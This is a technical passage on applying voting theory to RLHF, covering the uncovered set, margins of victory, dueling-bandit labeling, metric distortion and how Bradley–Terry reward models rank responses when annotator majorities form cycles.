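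For a member of the uncovered set, the margin of victory is the smallest entry in its row of the table of M² + M + I given earlier, ignoring the diagonal. Each off-diagonal entry counts the routes of one or two steps from one response to another. No two routes counted in the same entry share an arrow, so cutting them all takes one reversal per route. Brill and colleagues prove that a smallest set of reversals that cuts them all does not open a new route of one or two steps.

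One reversed result is enough to remove A, B or C from the set of winners. A drops out if B beats it, and both B and C drop out if A beats C. One reversal is also enough to add D, which enters if it beats A, so D has a margin of −1.

Counting results treats a 9–0 vote and a 5–4 vote as equally easy to reverse, so counting the individual labels that would have to change is often more informative. *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions* (Döring and Peters, 2024) extends the measure this way to Borda, Split Cycle and the weighted uncovered set. The margins for the nine annotators, measured in labels, are as follows.

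| | Uncovered set | Weighted uncovered set | Split Cycle | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −3 | −6 |
| D | −2 | −1 | −4 | −5 |

B's place among the winners depends heavily on the rule. One changed label can remove B from the uncovered set, but removing it from the weighted version takes five, because B keeps its large lead over C even if A overtakes C. Under Split Cycle, one changed label would make B a joint winner with A, since C's lead over A would then equal A's lead over B.

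These counts include changes that would make an annotator's preferences inconsistent. For example, D can enter the uncovered set if two annotators switch from A to D. But all nine prefer B to D, and the six who prefer A to D also prefer A to B. Anyone who switched only that label would prefer A to B, B to D and D to A. To stay consistent, the two annotators would also have to change their minds about B and D.

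Brill and colleagues show that, with n responses, an excluded response can always enter the uncovered set after at most log₂ n reversals, rounded up. Some response always beats at least half of the others. Removing that response and everything it beats, then repeating the process with the rest, takes at most about log₂ n rounds, and the responses chosen in those rounds together beat all the others. If the excluded response is made to beat each chosen response, it can reach every other response in at most two steps, which puts it in the uncovered set. For a hundred responses, this takes at most seven reversals out of 4,950 results. The top cycle is even easier to enter, because beating any one of its members is enough.

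No member of the top cycle, the uncovered set, the Banks set or the set of Copeland winners has a margin much above half the number of responses. Computing a member's margin is fast for all of these rules except the Banks set, for which it is NP-hard.

### Does the margin add anything to counting wins?

A follow-up paper, *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2020), proves that if x covers y, then x's margin is at least as high as y's under the top cycle, the uncovered set, Copeland and the Banks set.

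Under the top cycle, the margins add little to a count of wins, because a response with at least as many wins as another never has a lower margin. In large tournaments where coin flips decide each comparison, the way to remove a response from the winners with the fewest reversals is almost always to make it lose every comparison or to make some other response win every comparison. Copeland margins also never favour a response with fewer wins, although two responses with equal wins can have different margins.

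For the uncovered set and the Banks set, a response's number of wins does not determine its margin. In one of the paper's examples, seven responses have three wins each, but one stays in the uncovered set after any single reversal, while another can drop out. In an example with nine responses, one with three wins has a higher margin than one with four. These differences come from the number of separate short routes each response has to its rivals.

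Brill and colleagues also simulated tournaments with five to 30 options, generating 100 tournaments of each size from each of six random models. They computed margins for Copeland, the uncovered set, the top cycle and a rule that allows routes of up to three steps. They left out the Banks set because the calculation was too slow.

The uncovered set gave the most useful results. Regardless of how many options there were, an average of about two shared the highest margin in the models that drew results or individual preferences pair by pair, and about 1.4 did in the three models in which voters had consistent rankings. For the top cycle, a single option had the highest margin in about 73% of cases, but in the rest many options were usually tied.

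The researchers suggest choosing the uncovered options with the highest margin as a separate rule, though nobody had yet studied its properties thoroughly. This rule would not separate A, B and C, because each has a margin of one. Counting changed labels instead of changed results would favour A, because removing it from the winners takes two changed labels, while removing B or C takes only one.

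A response's margin does not give the probability that it will remain in the set of winners. A response with a margin of three can be in danger if all three results are near ties, while one with a margin of one is fairly safe if the single result it depends on was 9–0.

### When some comparisons are missing

Annotators may never have compared some pairs, or the vote may be too close to call. Suppose the developer knows only that A beats B and B beats C. If A also beats C, A is the Condorcet winner. If C beats A, the three form a cycle and all of them are in the uncovered set. A is therefore a necessary winner, meaning it wins whatever the missing result is. B and C are possible winners, meaning they win in at least one case. As Alqithami points out, filling the gap with a neutral 50% does not distinguish between the two cases.

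Brill and colleagues show that the margin of victory can also solve this problem. They fill in the missing results arbitrarily and give the known results so much weight that reversing one is never worthwhile. A response outside the resulting set of winners is a possible winner if it can enter the set without reversing a known result. A response inside the set is a necessary winner if it cannot drop out without reversing a known result.

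A simpler test bounds the uncovered set between an inner set, which it always contains, and an outer set, which always contains it. The inner set consists of every response with a known route of one or two steps to each of the others. The outer set consists of every response that isn't known to be covered. A response y is known to be covered if some x is known to beat it and, for every other response z, the developer knows either that z beats y or that x beats z, because no missing result can then give y a two-step route to x. If the inner and outer sets are equal, the developer knows the whole uncovered set, even if some results are missing.

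In the nine-annotator example, four results are enough to place A in the inner set and exclude D, regardless of the result between A and C: A beats B, A beats D, B beats C, and B beats D. A belongs to the set because it reaches B and D directly and C through B. The last three results exclude D, as shown earlier. If the true shares matched the nine votes, the sampling bound would require 228 labels to establish these four results with 95% confidence, compared with 988 for all six. A developer who wants one defensible answer can choose A and leave the close pair unresolved. The extra labels are needed only to decide whether B and C belong in the set.

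The developer has to decide which results count as known. One way is to put a confidence interval around each observed share and accept a result only if the interval excludes 50%. Alqithami shows that the two sets then enclose the true uncovered set with a chosen probability, provided the number of labels on each pair was fixed in advance.

With nine labels per pair, only B's 9–0 win over D counts as known by this standard, under exact binomial tests corrected for testing six pairs at once. The inner set is then empty, and the outer set contains all four responses.

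### Choosing which pair to label next

A developer can save labels by using the results so far to choose which pair annotators compare next. Researchers study this as the dueling bandit problem. At each step, an algorithm picks two of K options and observes which one wins. The probability that one option beats the other is fixed for each pair but unknown.

Many early algorithms assume that a Condorcet winner exists. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) warn that such an algorithm may never reach a decision if there is no Condorcet winner. Their methods search for a Copeland winner, an option with the most majority wins, which always exists.

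Their Copeland Confidence Bound algorithm keeps an upper and a lower estimate of every pair's share. After t comparisons, n of them on a given pair, the estimates lie

√(α · ln t / n)

above and below the observed share, where α is a constant greater than one half. The algorithm counts how many wins each option could have if all its upper estimates were right, and usually picks one with the highest count. It then looks for an opponent that is likely to prove this choice wrong, among the opponents whose result is still uncertain. It compares the two, updates the estimates, and repeats.

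The usual measure of performance is regret, which adds up how far the compared options fall short of the best. For Copeland winners, an option's score is the share of opponents it beats, and the regret of one comparison is twice the highest score minus the scores of the two options compared. In the nine-annotator example, A and B each beat two of their three opponents and C beats one. Comparing A with B has a regret of zero, and comparing A with C has a regret of 2 · 2/3 − 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

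After T comparisons, the algorithm's regret is of the order of K² + K log T. For a second algorithm, Scalable Copeland Bandits, it is of the order of K log K log T, which is lower when there are many options. Both bounds assume that no pair is exactly tied and that there are only a few Copeland winners, each with few losses. The second algorithm can waste comparisons on near-even pairs that do not matter. If the aim is to find one Copeland winner, C against A is such a pair, because A has at least as many wins as any other response even if it loses to C.

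*Dueling Bandits* (Ramamohan, Rajkumar and Agarwal, 2016) extends the approach to the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Banks set. Its method, UCB-TS, uses the same kind of confidence bounds but lets the developer choose pairs with a different procedure for each rule. The proof covers any procedure that meets two safety conditions. One governs when the algorithm may compare an option with itself and settle on it, and the other governs when it may compare two different options. The regret is on the order of K² log T.

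The guarantee is general, but the evidence that the method works well in practice is limited. Reviewers of *Dueling Bandits* noted that the experiments had fewer than 20 options and that the gains over an algorithm designed for Condorcet winners were small. One reviewer asked whether extra assumptions could reduce the K² to K. Aiming at Copeland winners doesn't by itself remove the K². In *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, Wu and Liu (2016) choose pairs by drawing random values from the current range of plausible shares, and their general bound for Copeland winners is also on the order of K² log T.

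Minimising regret suits a search engine that compares results on live users, where showing a poor option does harm. It is a less suitable goal for a developer who pays annotators, because every label costs about the same, however bad the two responses are. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), distinguishes regret from sample complexity, the number of comparisons an algorithm makes before it stops and returns a winner. For methods that assume nothing about how the pairs relate to one another, the survey gives sample complexities that grow with K².

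Near ties take many comparisons to resolve, however well the algorithm chooses which pairs to compare. Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain that the number of samples needed for a correct Copeland ranking can grow without limit as a share approaches 50%. One remedy is to choose a threshold ε and count a win as definite only if the share exceeds 50% by more than ε. Closer results count as undecided, and the algorithm doesn't have to settle them. With a threshold of ten percentage points, C against A would be undecided and the other five results would stand.

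Adaptive labeling also needs wider confidence intervals. A developer who checks an ordinary 95% interval after every label and stops once it excludes 50% will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance for the interval to exclude 50% by accident. The ln t in the formula above widens the interval to account for this. The bandit results assume that every label is independent, so their guarantees don't cover an algorithm that keeps sending a close pair back to the same nine annotators.

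### Reporting a probability for each response

A developer can report how likely each response is to be in the set of winners instead of announcing a fixed set. In the method Alqithami describes, the developer starts with a prior belief about each pair's true share and updates it with the votes. The developer then draws a share for every pair from the updated beliefs, works out the uncovered set for those shares, and repeats this many times. The fraction of draws in which a response appears in the uncovered set estimates its posterior probability of membership.

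If every share of the public preferring C to A, from 0 to 100%, was equally likely before the nine annotators voted, then a 5–4 vote for C gives a 62% probability that a majority of the public prefers C. The probability is 83% after a 6–3 vote, 95% after a 7–2 vote and 99.9% after a 9–0 vote. The first column of the table below combines these probabilities, treating the six pairs as independent.

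| | Pairs treated as independent | Only the three observed rankings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 85% |
| B | 72% | 69% |
| C | 45% | 61% |
| D | 17% | 0% |

The second column uses a different model of the same votes. It assumes that everyone in the public holds one of the three rankings the annotators gave, with all proportions of the three equally likely beforehand. Everyone then prefers B to D, so D can never be in the uncovered set. The first model discards this information, because it allows the public to prefer D to A while preferring A to B and B to D. But the second model is too restrictive, since a larger panel would probably include somebody with a fourth ranking.

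The probabilities depend on the model as well as the data, especially for C and D. They are still more informative than a list of A, B and C, which doesn't show that A's place is much more secure than C's. They also differ from the smoothed membership scores that some training methods use. With three responses and no data, Alqithami's smoothed score is 5/8 for each response, while the posterior probability under an even prior is 1/2.

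Alqithami tested several posterior models on 36 sets of human preferences from sources not used to fit the models. A simple model that starts every pair with half a vote on each side recovered the uncovered set slightly better than two learned models, with an F1 score of 0.874 against 0.870 and 0.837. F1 measures overlap and equals one for a perfect match. The test was weak because only three of the 36 uncovered sets contained more than one option but not all of them.

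A method can also score well on overlap while rarely finding the exact set. In Alqithami's simulations with 24 options, the best version of a trained predictor averaged an F1 of 0.67 on uncovered sets of that intermediate kind, but it matched the set exactly in only 1.16% of cases. A developer with that many responses would do better to report the few with the highest probabilities than to claim to know the whole set.

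## What if annotators disagree in their values rather than make errors?

Collecting more labels can correct for annotators' errors, but it cannot resolve a conflict of values. If 60% of the public likes short answers and 40% likes long ones, the developer still has to decide how far to accommodate the 40%.

### What are the annotators for?

That decision depends on why the developer consulted annotators. Coyne calls the three roles described earlier extension, evidence and authority. In extension, annotators stand in for the developer. In evidence, they provide information about a fact or about a community's tastes. In authority, they represent the public, so their choice counts because of who they are rather than because it is likely to be correct.

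The meaning of a cycle depends on the annotators' role. A developer who uses annotators as stand-ins can read A, B and C and choose one. If annotators are judging a fact, such as which response gives the more accurate dose of a medicine, at least one majority in the cycle must be wrong, and better-informed annotators may help. If they are reporting a community's tastes, the cycle may accurately describe those tastes. The size of each split then matters, which counts against the uncovered set, since it uses only which response wins each pair. If annotators have authority, the developer needs a rule that the losing side has some reason to accept.

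Coyne finds all three models in published work. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT describes aligning InstructGPT to the researchers' own preferences, and the team used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cutoff when selecting annotators. In another 2022 paper, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Combining the models can defeat their purpose, because removing annotators who disagree with the developer makes sense if they stand in for the developer, but not if they are supposed to represent the public.

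Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments for each quality. The developer can largely decide on tone, annotators with relevant knowledge can check a dose, and a representative panel can decide whether the model should take sides in a political controversy. On this view, it may be up to the developer to settle the Schrödinger's cat dispute, which is about length and technical detail.

### Different populations, identical comparisons

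Pairwise totals may leave out information that a developer who does want to represent the public needs. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues describe two populations that rank six language models, a to f. In the first, 60% rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. The second has ten equal groups with different rankings. For every pair of models, exactly 60% of each population prefer the alphabetically earlier one.

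| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Rank a first | 60% | 50% |
| Rank a last | 40% | 20% |
| Rank f first | 40% | 0% |
| Have their favourite among a, b and c | 60% | 100% |

Any rule that uses only pairwise totals must give both populations the same result. Borda, ranked pairs, the uncovered set and maximal lotteries all select a, which is the Condorcet winner in both. Neither population has a majority cycle that would suggest a problem.

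The totals don't show which answers came from the same person. In the first population, everybody who prefers a to b also prefers b to c, but in the second, only half of those who prefer a to b do. A developer can therefore tell the two populations apart by keeping annotator identifiers and asking each person about several pairs.

The difference matters most when the developer can offer several options. Haghtalab and colleagues call a shortlist of k options locally stable if, for every option left out, at most 1/k of users prefer it to everything on the list. The shortlist a, b, c fails in the first population, because 40% of users prefer f to all three, and passes in the second. Any shortlist of one option meets the condition, because 1/k is then 100%.

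Their method for choosing a shortlist of k options requires each user to make a number of comparisons roughly proportional to k. They prove that at most about 16/k of users will prefer any single left-out option to everything on the list. This guarantee gives no information for lists of 16 or fewer, but they report much better results in simulations based on LMArena votes.

### How bad can the chosen response be?

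Pairwise totals also don't measure how strongly annotators feel. Metric distortion is one measure of how much harm this could do. It extends the spatial model to any distances that satisfy the triangle inequality, and treats annotators as worse off the farther they are from the chosen response. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio between the annotators' total distance from its choice and their total distance from the best response, over all distances that fit their rankings.

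Even in a tie between two responses, a rule can pick the worse one. Suppose half of the annotators prefer x, half prefer y, and the rule picks x. Those who prefer y may be located at y, while those who prefer x are almost midway between the two but slightly closer to x. If x and y are one unit apart, the annotators' average distance is about 3/4 to x and 1/4 to y. The ratio can be arbitrarily close to three, so no deterministic rule can guarantee a lower one.

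Elliot Anshelevich and colleagues proved in 2015 that any response in the uncovered set has a distortion of at most five. A short proof adapts an argument from Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules*. Let y be the best response, x an uncovered one, D the distance between them and m the number of annotators. Write S(x) for the total cost of x. Nobody is more than D farther from x than from y, so

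S(x) ≤ S(y) + mD.

By the two-step test, x either beats y or beats some z that beats y. The rest of the proof shows that S(y) is at least mD/4, which gives S(x) ≤ 5S(y).

- If x beats y, at least half of the annotators are no farther from x than from y. Each of them is at least D/2 from y, so together they contribute at least mD/4.
- If x goes through z, let e be the distance between z and y. Everyone who prefers z to y is at least e/2 from y. If e is at least D, this majority alone contributes mD/4.
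- If e is less than D, everyone who prefers x to z is at least (D − e)/2 from y, and anyone in both majorities is at least D/2 from y, which is the sum of the two bounds. Adding up the two majorities gives at least (m/2)(e/2) + (m/2)(D − e)/2 = mD/4.

In the direct case, the bound improves to three, because only the annotators who prefer y can be farther from x than from y.

Munagala and Wang use the vote shares to balance the two cases. In their version of the uncovered set, x needs only a share s of the vote against y, or against some z that gets 1 − s against y. The direct bound becomes 2/s − 1 and the indirect bound 1 + 2/(1 − s). Both equal 2 + √5, or about 4.24, when s ≈ 38.2%.

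This set differs from the weighted uncovered set described earlier and gives a different result for the nine annotators. A response now needs four votes in the first step and six in the second. A and C qualify, but B does not, because it has only three votes against A and can't qualify through C, which has only five votes against A. Being in the set only limits how bad C could be. It doesn't make C better than B, which seven of the nine prefer to C. A has a stronger guarantee, because Munagala and Wang report that ranked pairs, which picks A, has a distortion of at most three when no cycle contains more than four responses. Without that limit on cycle length, its distortion is at least five.

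| What the rule can use | Known limit on distortion |
|---|---|
| Majority results | At most 5 for any choice from the uncovered set |
| Pairwise shares | At most 4.24 for the 2019 weighted rule; at least 3.11 for any deterministic rule |
| Full rankings, no randomness | 3 for the best rule |
| Full rankings and randomness | At most 2.753 for a 2023 rule; at least 2.11 for any rule |

Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved in 2020 that some deterministic rule always achieves a factor of three, as Munagala and Wang had conjectured. The rule needs full rankings, because different populations can have the same pairwise totals. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) explains how to turn this into a lower bound. For each option, one constructs a population in which that option is a poor choice, keeping the pairwise totals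 the same across populations. A deterministic rule that uses only the totals picks the same option every time, so it chooses poorly in at least one of these populations. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025) uses an example with five options to prove that such a rule cannot guarantee a factor below about 3.11.

Randomising can improve the guarantee. In the tied example, a coin flip halves the risk of picking x and lowers the ratio to two. In general, picking a random annotator's favourite guarantees a ratio of at most three. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) lowers this bound to 2.753 by mixing maximal lotteries with other rules, such as picking a random annotator's favourite from a weighted uncovered set.

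Asking how strongly people feel may help more. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) proves that, if each pairwise result suitably accounts for preference strength, any choice from the resulting uncovered set has a distortion of at most two. But the proof assumes the reported strengths are accurate, and the unstable ratings described earlier give some reason to doubt that annotators could report them accurately.

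All of these guarantees assume that people's dissatisfaction behaves like a distance and can be added across people. Munagala and Wang note that many common rules have unlimited distortion without the distance assumption. The guarantees also concern total dissatisfaction, so a response can do well by this measure while serving a minority badly.

### When the mix of annotators changes

The earlier example with English and Spanish speakers showed how abruptly a maximal lottery can change when the population shifts slightly. The robust lottery that Khalaf and colleagues propose considers a whole set of possible margin tables, 𝓜. It chooses the probabilities p that maximise

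V(p) = min over M in 𝓜 of min over q of pᵀMq,

where q is any opposing lottery and pᵀMq is the average margin of p over q in table M. When the groups are known, each table corresponds to a different mix of them. A radius ρ says how much of the population can shift from some groups to others. At ρ = 0, the result is an ordinary maximal lottery for the observed mix. At ρ = 1, it protects against every possible mix, including one group making up the whole population.

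In the example, the two groups disagree only about models 1 and 3. With 51% English speakers, the ordinary lottery always picks model 1, which only 20% of Spanish speakers prefer to model 3. At ρ = 1, the robust lottery picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third of the time. In either group, it wins at least 40% of comparisons against any model.

The drawback is that everyone gets model 2 a third of the time, although 80% of each group prefers model 1 to it. Model 2 is included as a hedge because Spanish speakers prefer it to model 3.

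Khalaf and colleagues prove that a robust lottery can put all its probability on a single model whenever that model beats or ties every rival in every table. Adding weaker copies of a model doesn't take probability away from the other models. Unlike a maximal lottery, however, a robust lottery that is best for each of two sets of tables may no longer be best when the sets are mixed.

They tested the method on human votes from LMArena, HUMAINE and Search Arena, and on correct answers to standard benchmarks from Open LLM. The LMArena test mentioned earlier used 37,109 votes on 23 models, with prompts in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. The gain for the worst-served group also appeared on held-out votes and grew with ρ, while the best-served groups did modestly worse. The lottery's win rates on held-out votes differed from those on the votes used to compute it by about 6% at ρ = 0 and about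 2% at ρ = 1.

The evidence that the language groups want different things is weaker. For the five model pairs with the most disagreement, two randomly drawn groups favoured different models 42–47% of the time. But this measure ignores the size of each majority, and some of the groups were tiny, so some of these reversals could easily be noise. The most divisive pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4, had 54 comparisons in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and five in Chinese.

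Sampling error in the group sizes is a poor reason to choose a large ρ. For four groups and 37,109 votes, Khalaf and colleagues' formula gives a radius of only about 2.5% at 95% confidence. Choosing a much larger radius means either expecting the mix of users to change or deciding that small groups deserve protection whatever their size.

### Permanent minorities

Under majority rules, including the uncovered set, the same people can lose every time. If more than half of the annotators share one ranking, they decide every pairwise comparison, so their favourite is the Condorcet winner and the only member of the uncovered set. If the 60% and 40% in the first population above disagreed in this way on a thousand prompts, the 40% would lose on all of them.

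Coyne uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for the failure to take account of a minority when it matters ethically. The losing side has more reason to accept majority rule when people vote on many questions and have a chance of winning some of them. A fixed minority has no such chance. Pairwise data without annotator identifiers cannot show whether the same annotators lose from one prompt to the next.

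Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose giving each response a probability related to the share of people who rank it first. Picking a random annotator's favourite would match those shares exactly, but pairwise totals do not reveal them, as the two populations show. The totals do set an upper limit. If 60% prefer some other response to x, at most 40% can rank x first. So the limit for each response is its lowest vote share against any rival:

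u(x) = min over y of the share who prefer x to y.

The method picks each response with a probability proportional to u(x). For the nine annotators, the limits u(x) are 4/9 for A, 3/9 for B, 2/9 for C and zero for D. These add up to one, so they must equal the true shares of first choices, which makes the method exactly proportional here. It picks A 44% of the time, B 33% and C 22%, whereas the maximal lottery picks them 56%, 11% and 33% of the time.

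The method does much worse on the two populations with hidden differences. The limits are 60% for a and 40% for each of the other five, so it picks a with a probability of 23% and each of the others with a probability of 15%. In the first population, it picks b, c, d or e 62% of the time, although nobody ranks any of them first.

Near-copies can distort the result too. Suppose the developer adds a near-copy of A that every annotator ranks next to A, and the nine annotators split 5–4 over which is better. Both versions have a limit of 4/9, so their combined probability rises from 44% to 62%.

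A proportional method also cannot be Condorcet consistent. If 51% of annotators rank x first and 49% rank y first, a Condorcet-consistent rule always picks x, while a proportional rule must sometimes pick y. Kim and colleagues add a setting that moves gradually from their proportional rule to minimax, which always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one.

They tried the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. To measure proportionality, they divided each film's probability of being picked by the share of people who ranked it first, and took the lowest of these ratios.

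| Method | Win rate against a random film | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 77.8% | 0 |
| Maximal lottery | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional setting | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Near-minimax setting | 77.8% | 0 |

So full proportional treatment lowered the win rate by about 18 percentage points. The evidence from language models is weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on preferences that GPT-4.1 supplied for groups with different levels of expertise. Proportionality was 0.143, compared with 0.132 for a standard training method, and the win rate was slightly lower. For groups that preferred different styles, proportionality rose more, from 0.379 to 0.501. No human annotators took part in either test.

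Selective preference aggregation, another proposal from 2025, leaves responses unranked when annotators are too divided. Suppose a developer accepts a ranking of two responses only if at least two thirds of annotators agree with it. For the nine annotators, this drops only C's 5–4 win over A. But the remaining results put A above B and B above C, which implies that A is above C, and only four annotators agree with that.

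To avoid such implied rankings, the developer can sort responses into tiers and require two-thirds agreement on the order of any two responses in different tiers. Responses in a majority cycle must then share a tier, so all four end up in one. This single tier reflects the annotators' split over A, B and C, but it discards their unanimous view that B is better than D.

In the two populations with 60–40 splits, this method would rank nothing. It would keep the 60% from outvoting the 40%, but it would also give the majority's preferences no extra weight. The model would still have to answer users, so if training left out the disputed pairs, its answers would depend largely on its existing tendencies.

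## What does a standard reward model do with a cycle?

A reward model gives each response one score, and no set of scores can reproduce a majority cycle. To match the nine annotators' majorities, A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A, which would put A's score above itself. Any fitted scores therefore contradict at least one majority, and which ones they contradict depends on the loss function, which pairs people compared, and whether the developer merged the labels first.

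### The Bradley–Terry loss

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a random annotator prefers x to y with probability

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If r(x) is the score of x, the model's odds that x beats y are e raised to the power r(x) − r(y). Equal scores therefore give x a 50% chance of beating y, and a one-point lead gives it a 73% chance. The leads around any cycle add up to zero, so the model's odds around the cycle must multiply to one. The nine annotators' odds are 2 for A over B, 3.5 for B over C and 1.25 for C over A, which multiply to 8.75, so no scores can reproduce all three.

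To find the closest fit, training minimises

L(r) = −Σ P(x ≻ y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where P(x ≻ y) is the share who prefer x to y and the sum runs over every pair in both orders. Suppose the developer knows every share exactly, gives each pair equal weight, and lets each response have any score. Then the scores that minimise the loss rank the responses by Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Raising r(x) slightly changes the loss at a rate of

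Σ [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x ≻ y)],

summed over all the other responses y. At the minimum this rate is zero, so the vote total that the model predicts for x equals its actual total. Adding one half to both sides, as if x tied with itself, gives

f(r(x)) = 1/2 + Σ P(x ≻ y), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z))

and the sum in f runs over all responses z, including x. The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t. So one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher vote total, which is the Borda order.

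Ernst Zermelo published the key equation in 1929, and several statisticians rediscovered it, but they assumed that preferences followed the model. The version above doesn't require that assumption, and Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF in 2024.

The proof requires the loss to have a minimum at finite scores. There is no such minimum if the responses can be split into two groups so that every vote between them favours the same group, because moving the groups' scores further apart always lowers the loss. The 9–0 vote for B over D does not cause this problem, since some annotators prefer D to A and some prefer A to B.

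### The nine annotators' scores

Minimising the loss gives scores of about 0.67 for B, 0.30 for A, −0.42 for D and −0.54 for C, which rank the options in Borda order. The table compares the real votes with the votes these scores predict.

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 41% |
| B over C | 78% | 77% |
| C over A | 56% | 30% |
| A over D | 67% | 67% |
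| B over D | 100% | 75% |
| D over C | 78% | 53% |

The scores reverse two majorities, A's 6–3 win over B and C's 5–4 win over A. The ranking A, B, D, C would have reversed only C's win over A.

D also scores above C because it has one more vote in total, although B covers D and C is in the uncovered set. A developer who used these scores to shorten the list to three would keep D, which everyone ranks below B, and drop C.

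Fine-tuning then turns scores into probabilities. In the usual method, a penalty keeps the new model close to the original one. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result, in which the probability of a response is proportional to

(its original probability) · e^(β · r),

where a larger β means stronger optimisation. If all four responses start out equally likely, β = 1 gives B 43%, A 30%, D 14% and C 13%. At β = 5, B gets 86% and A gets 13%. Strong optimisation almost eliminates D, but it also makes the model nearly always give B, although six of the nine annotators prefer A.

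*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging such probabilities directly. If the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, β = 1 and equal starting probabilities reproduce every pairwise share. Otherwise, the paper suggests dividing annotators into groups whose votes do fit, then averaging the groups' probabilities, weighted by group size. Standard reward modelling can fail this test. The paper also suggests using each response's share of first choices as a rough substitute for finding the groups.

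### Missing a Condorcet winner

The same loss can produce a ranking that contradicts the majority even when there is no cycle. In the colour example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, blue is the Condorcet winner but red has the higher Borda score. The fitted scores give red a 58% chance of beating blue, although only 40% of the group prefers red to blue.

They checked this by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 labels, each from a random member of the group comparing a random pair of colours, and trained a reward model on them. They then optimised Gemma against the reward model, and it named red almost every time. When they left out green, it named blue almost every time.

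With a symmetrical cycle among the three colours, the model chose green with a probability close to one, even though all three have the same Borda score in that population. With about 683 labels on each pair, random sampling alone would typically leave their win rates a percentage point or two apart, and optimisation can turn a tiny lead into near certainty. These tests used simulated people and one-word answers, so they confirm that the theorem describes real training in a simple case, but not how often real reward models miss a Condorcet winner.

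### Which pairs did people compare?

When some pairs are missing, the scores can depend as much on which pairs were compared as on the votes. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) illustrates this with three responses in a cycle. In the symmetrical case, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

| Pair nobody compared | Order of the fitted scores |
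|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C |
| A and B | B, C, A |
| B and C | C, A, B |

In the first case, the scores match both observed shares exactly. A leads B by ln 2, and B leads C by ln 2, so the model predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C. In fact, 67% prefer C to A. Testing the model on more votes about the same two pairs would not reveal the mistake.

Missing pairs matter for the nine annotators too. If nobody compares A with C, the closest pair, the Borda theorem no longer applies, and refitting the scores changes the winner, putting A narrowly above B.

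Even if every pair appears, some may appear more often than others. Suppose the developer creates each pair by drawing two responses independently from a language model. The theorem still holds, but the Borda score now averages over opponents, weighted by how often the model generates each one. For the nine annotators, B outscores A exactly when C and D together make up more than a third of the draws. If they make up less than a third, A comes first, even though the annotators' preferences are the same.

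### Majority-vote labels

Merging several annotators' labels into one majority label before training makes the same loss rank responses by their Copeland scores instead, as Xiao and colleagues and Halpern and colleagues point out. Each share P(x ≻ y) becomes 1 if x wins the majority vote and 0 if it loses, so the vote total in the proof becomes the number of majority wins.

For the nine annotators, A and B then tie for first and C and D tie for last. The difference in reward between the two pairs is ln 3, so the model predicts that A and B each beat C or D 75% of the time.

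This means the response that an ordinary reward model scores highest must be in the uncovered set, because a response with the most majority wins is never covered, as shown earlier. The proof requires the annotators to judge every pair equally often with no tied votes, each response to have its own free score, and the loss to have a finite minimum.

Training on split votes gives no such guarantee. In the example with different margins, where the maximal lottery gave D some probability, B covers D, but D has the highest Borda score because its nine-vote lead over C outweighs its one-vote losses to A and B. A reward model trained on the split votes would therefore put D first, while one trained on majority labels would put A and B first.

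The guarantee applies only to the top of the ranking. A covered response always scores below the response that covers it, but it can score as high as an uncovered one. For example, D scores as high as C.

With majority labels, the loss has a finite minimum only if the top cycle contains every response. Otherwise, every response in the top cycle beats every response outside it, so widening the gap between the two groups' rewards always lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no finite minimum when a Condorcet winner exists, even though that is the case where the right answer is clearest.

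A small penalty on large scores fixes this. Adding (λ/2) · Σ r(x)² to the loss, for any λ above zero, changes the condition at the minimum to

f(r(x)) + λ · r(x) = 1/2 + (majority wins of x).

The left side still increases with r(x), so the scores still follow the order by majority wins, and the penalty guarantees that finite scores minimize the loss. Without the penalty, any scores whose loss is close enough to the lowest possible also rank a response with more wins above one with fewer.

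Majority labels make the scores more sensitive to close votes. If one annotator switched from C to A, A's total in the split votes would rise only from 16 to 17, and the order would stay B, A, D, C. With majority labels, A would go from sharing first place with B to beating B, C and D, and its lead would grow until the penalty or the end of training stopped it.

### Does one label per pair have the same effect?

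Xiao and colleagues argue that standard RLHF often behaves like the majority-label version by accident. Labels are expensive, so developers usually pay for only one per pair. Each observed share is then 1 or 0, and the loss ranks responses by how many labels they win. A response that wins every comparison comes first. They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well despite failing many tests from voting theory.

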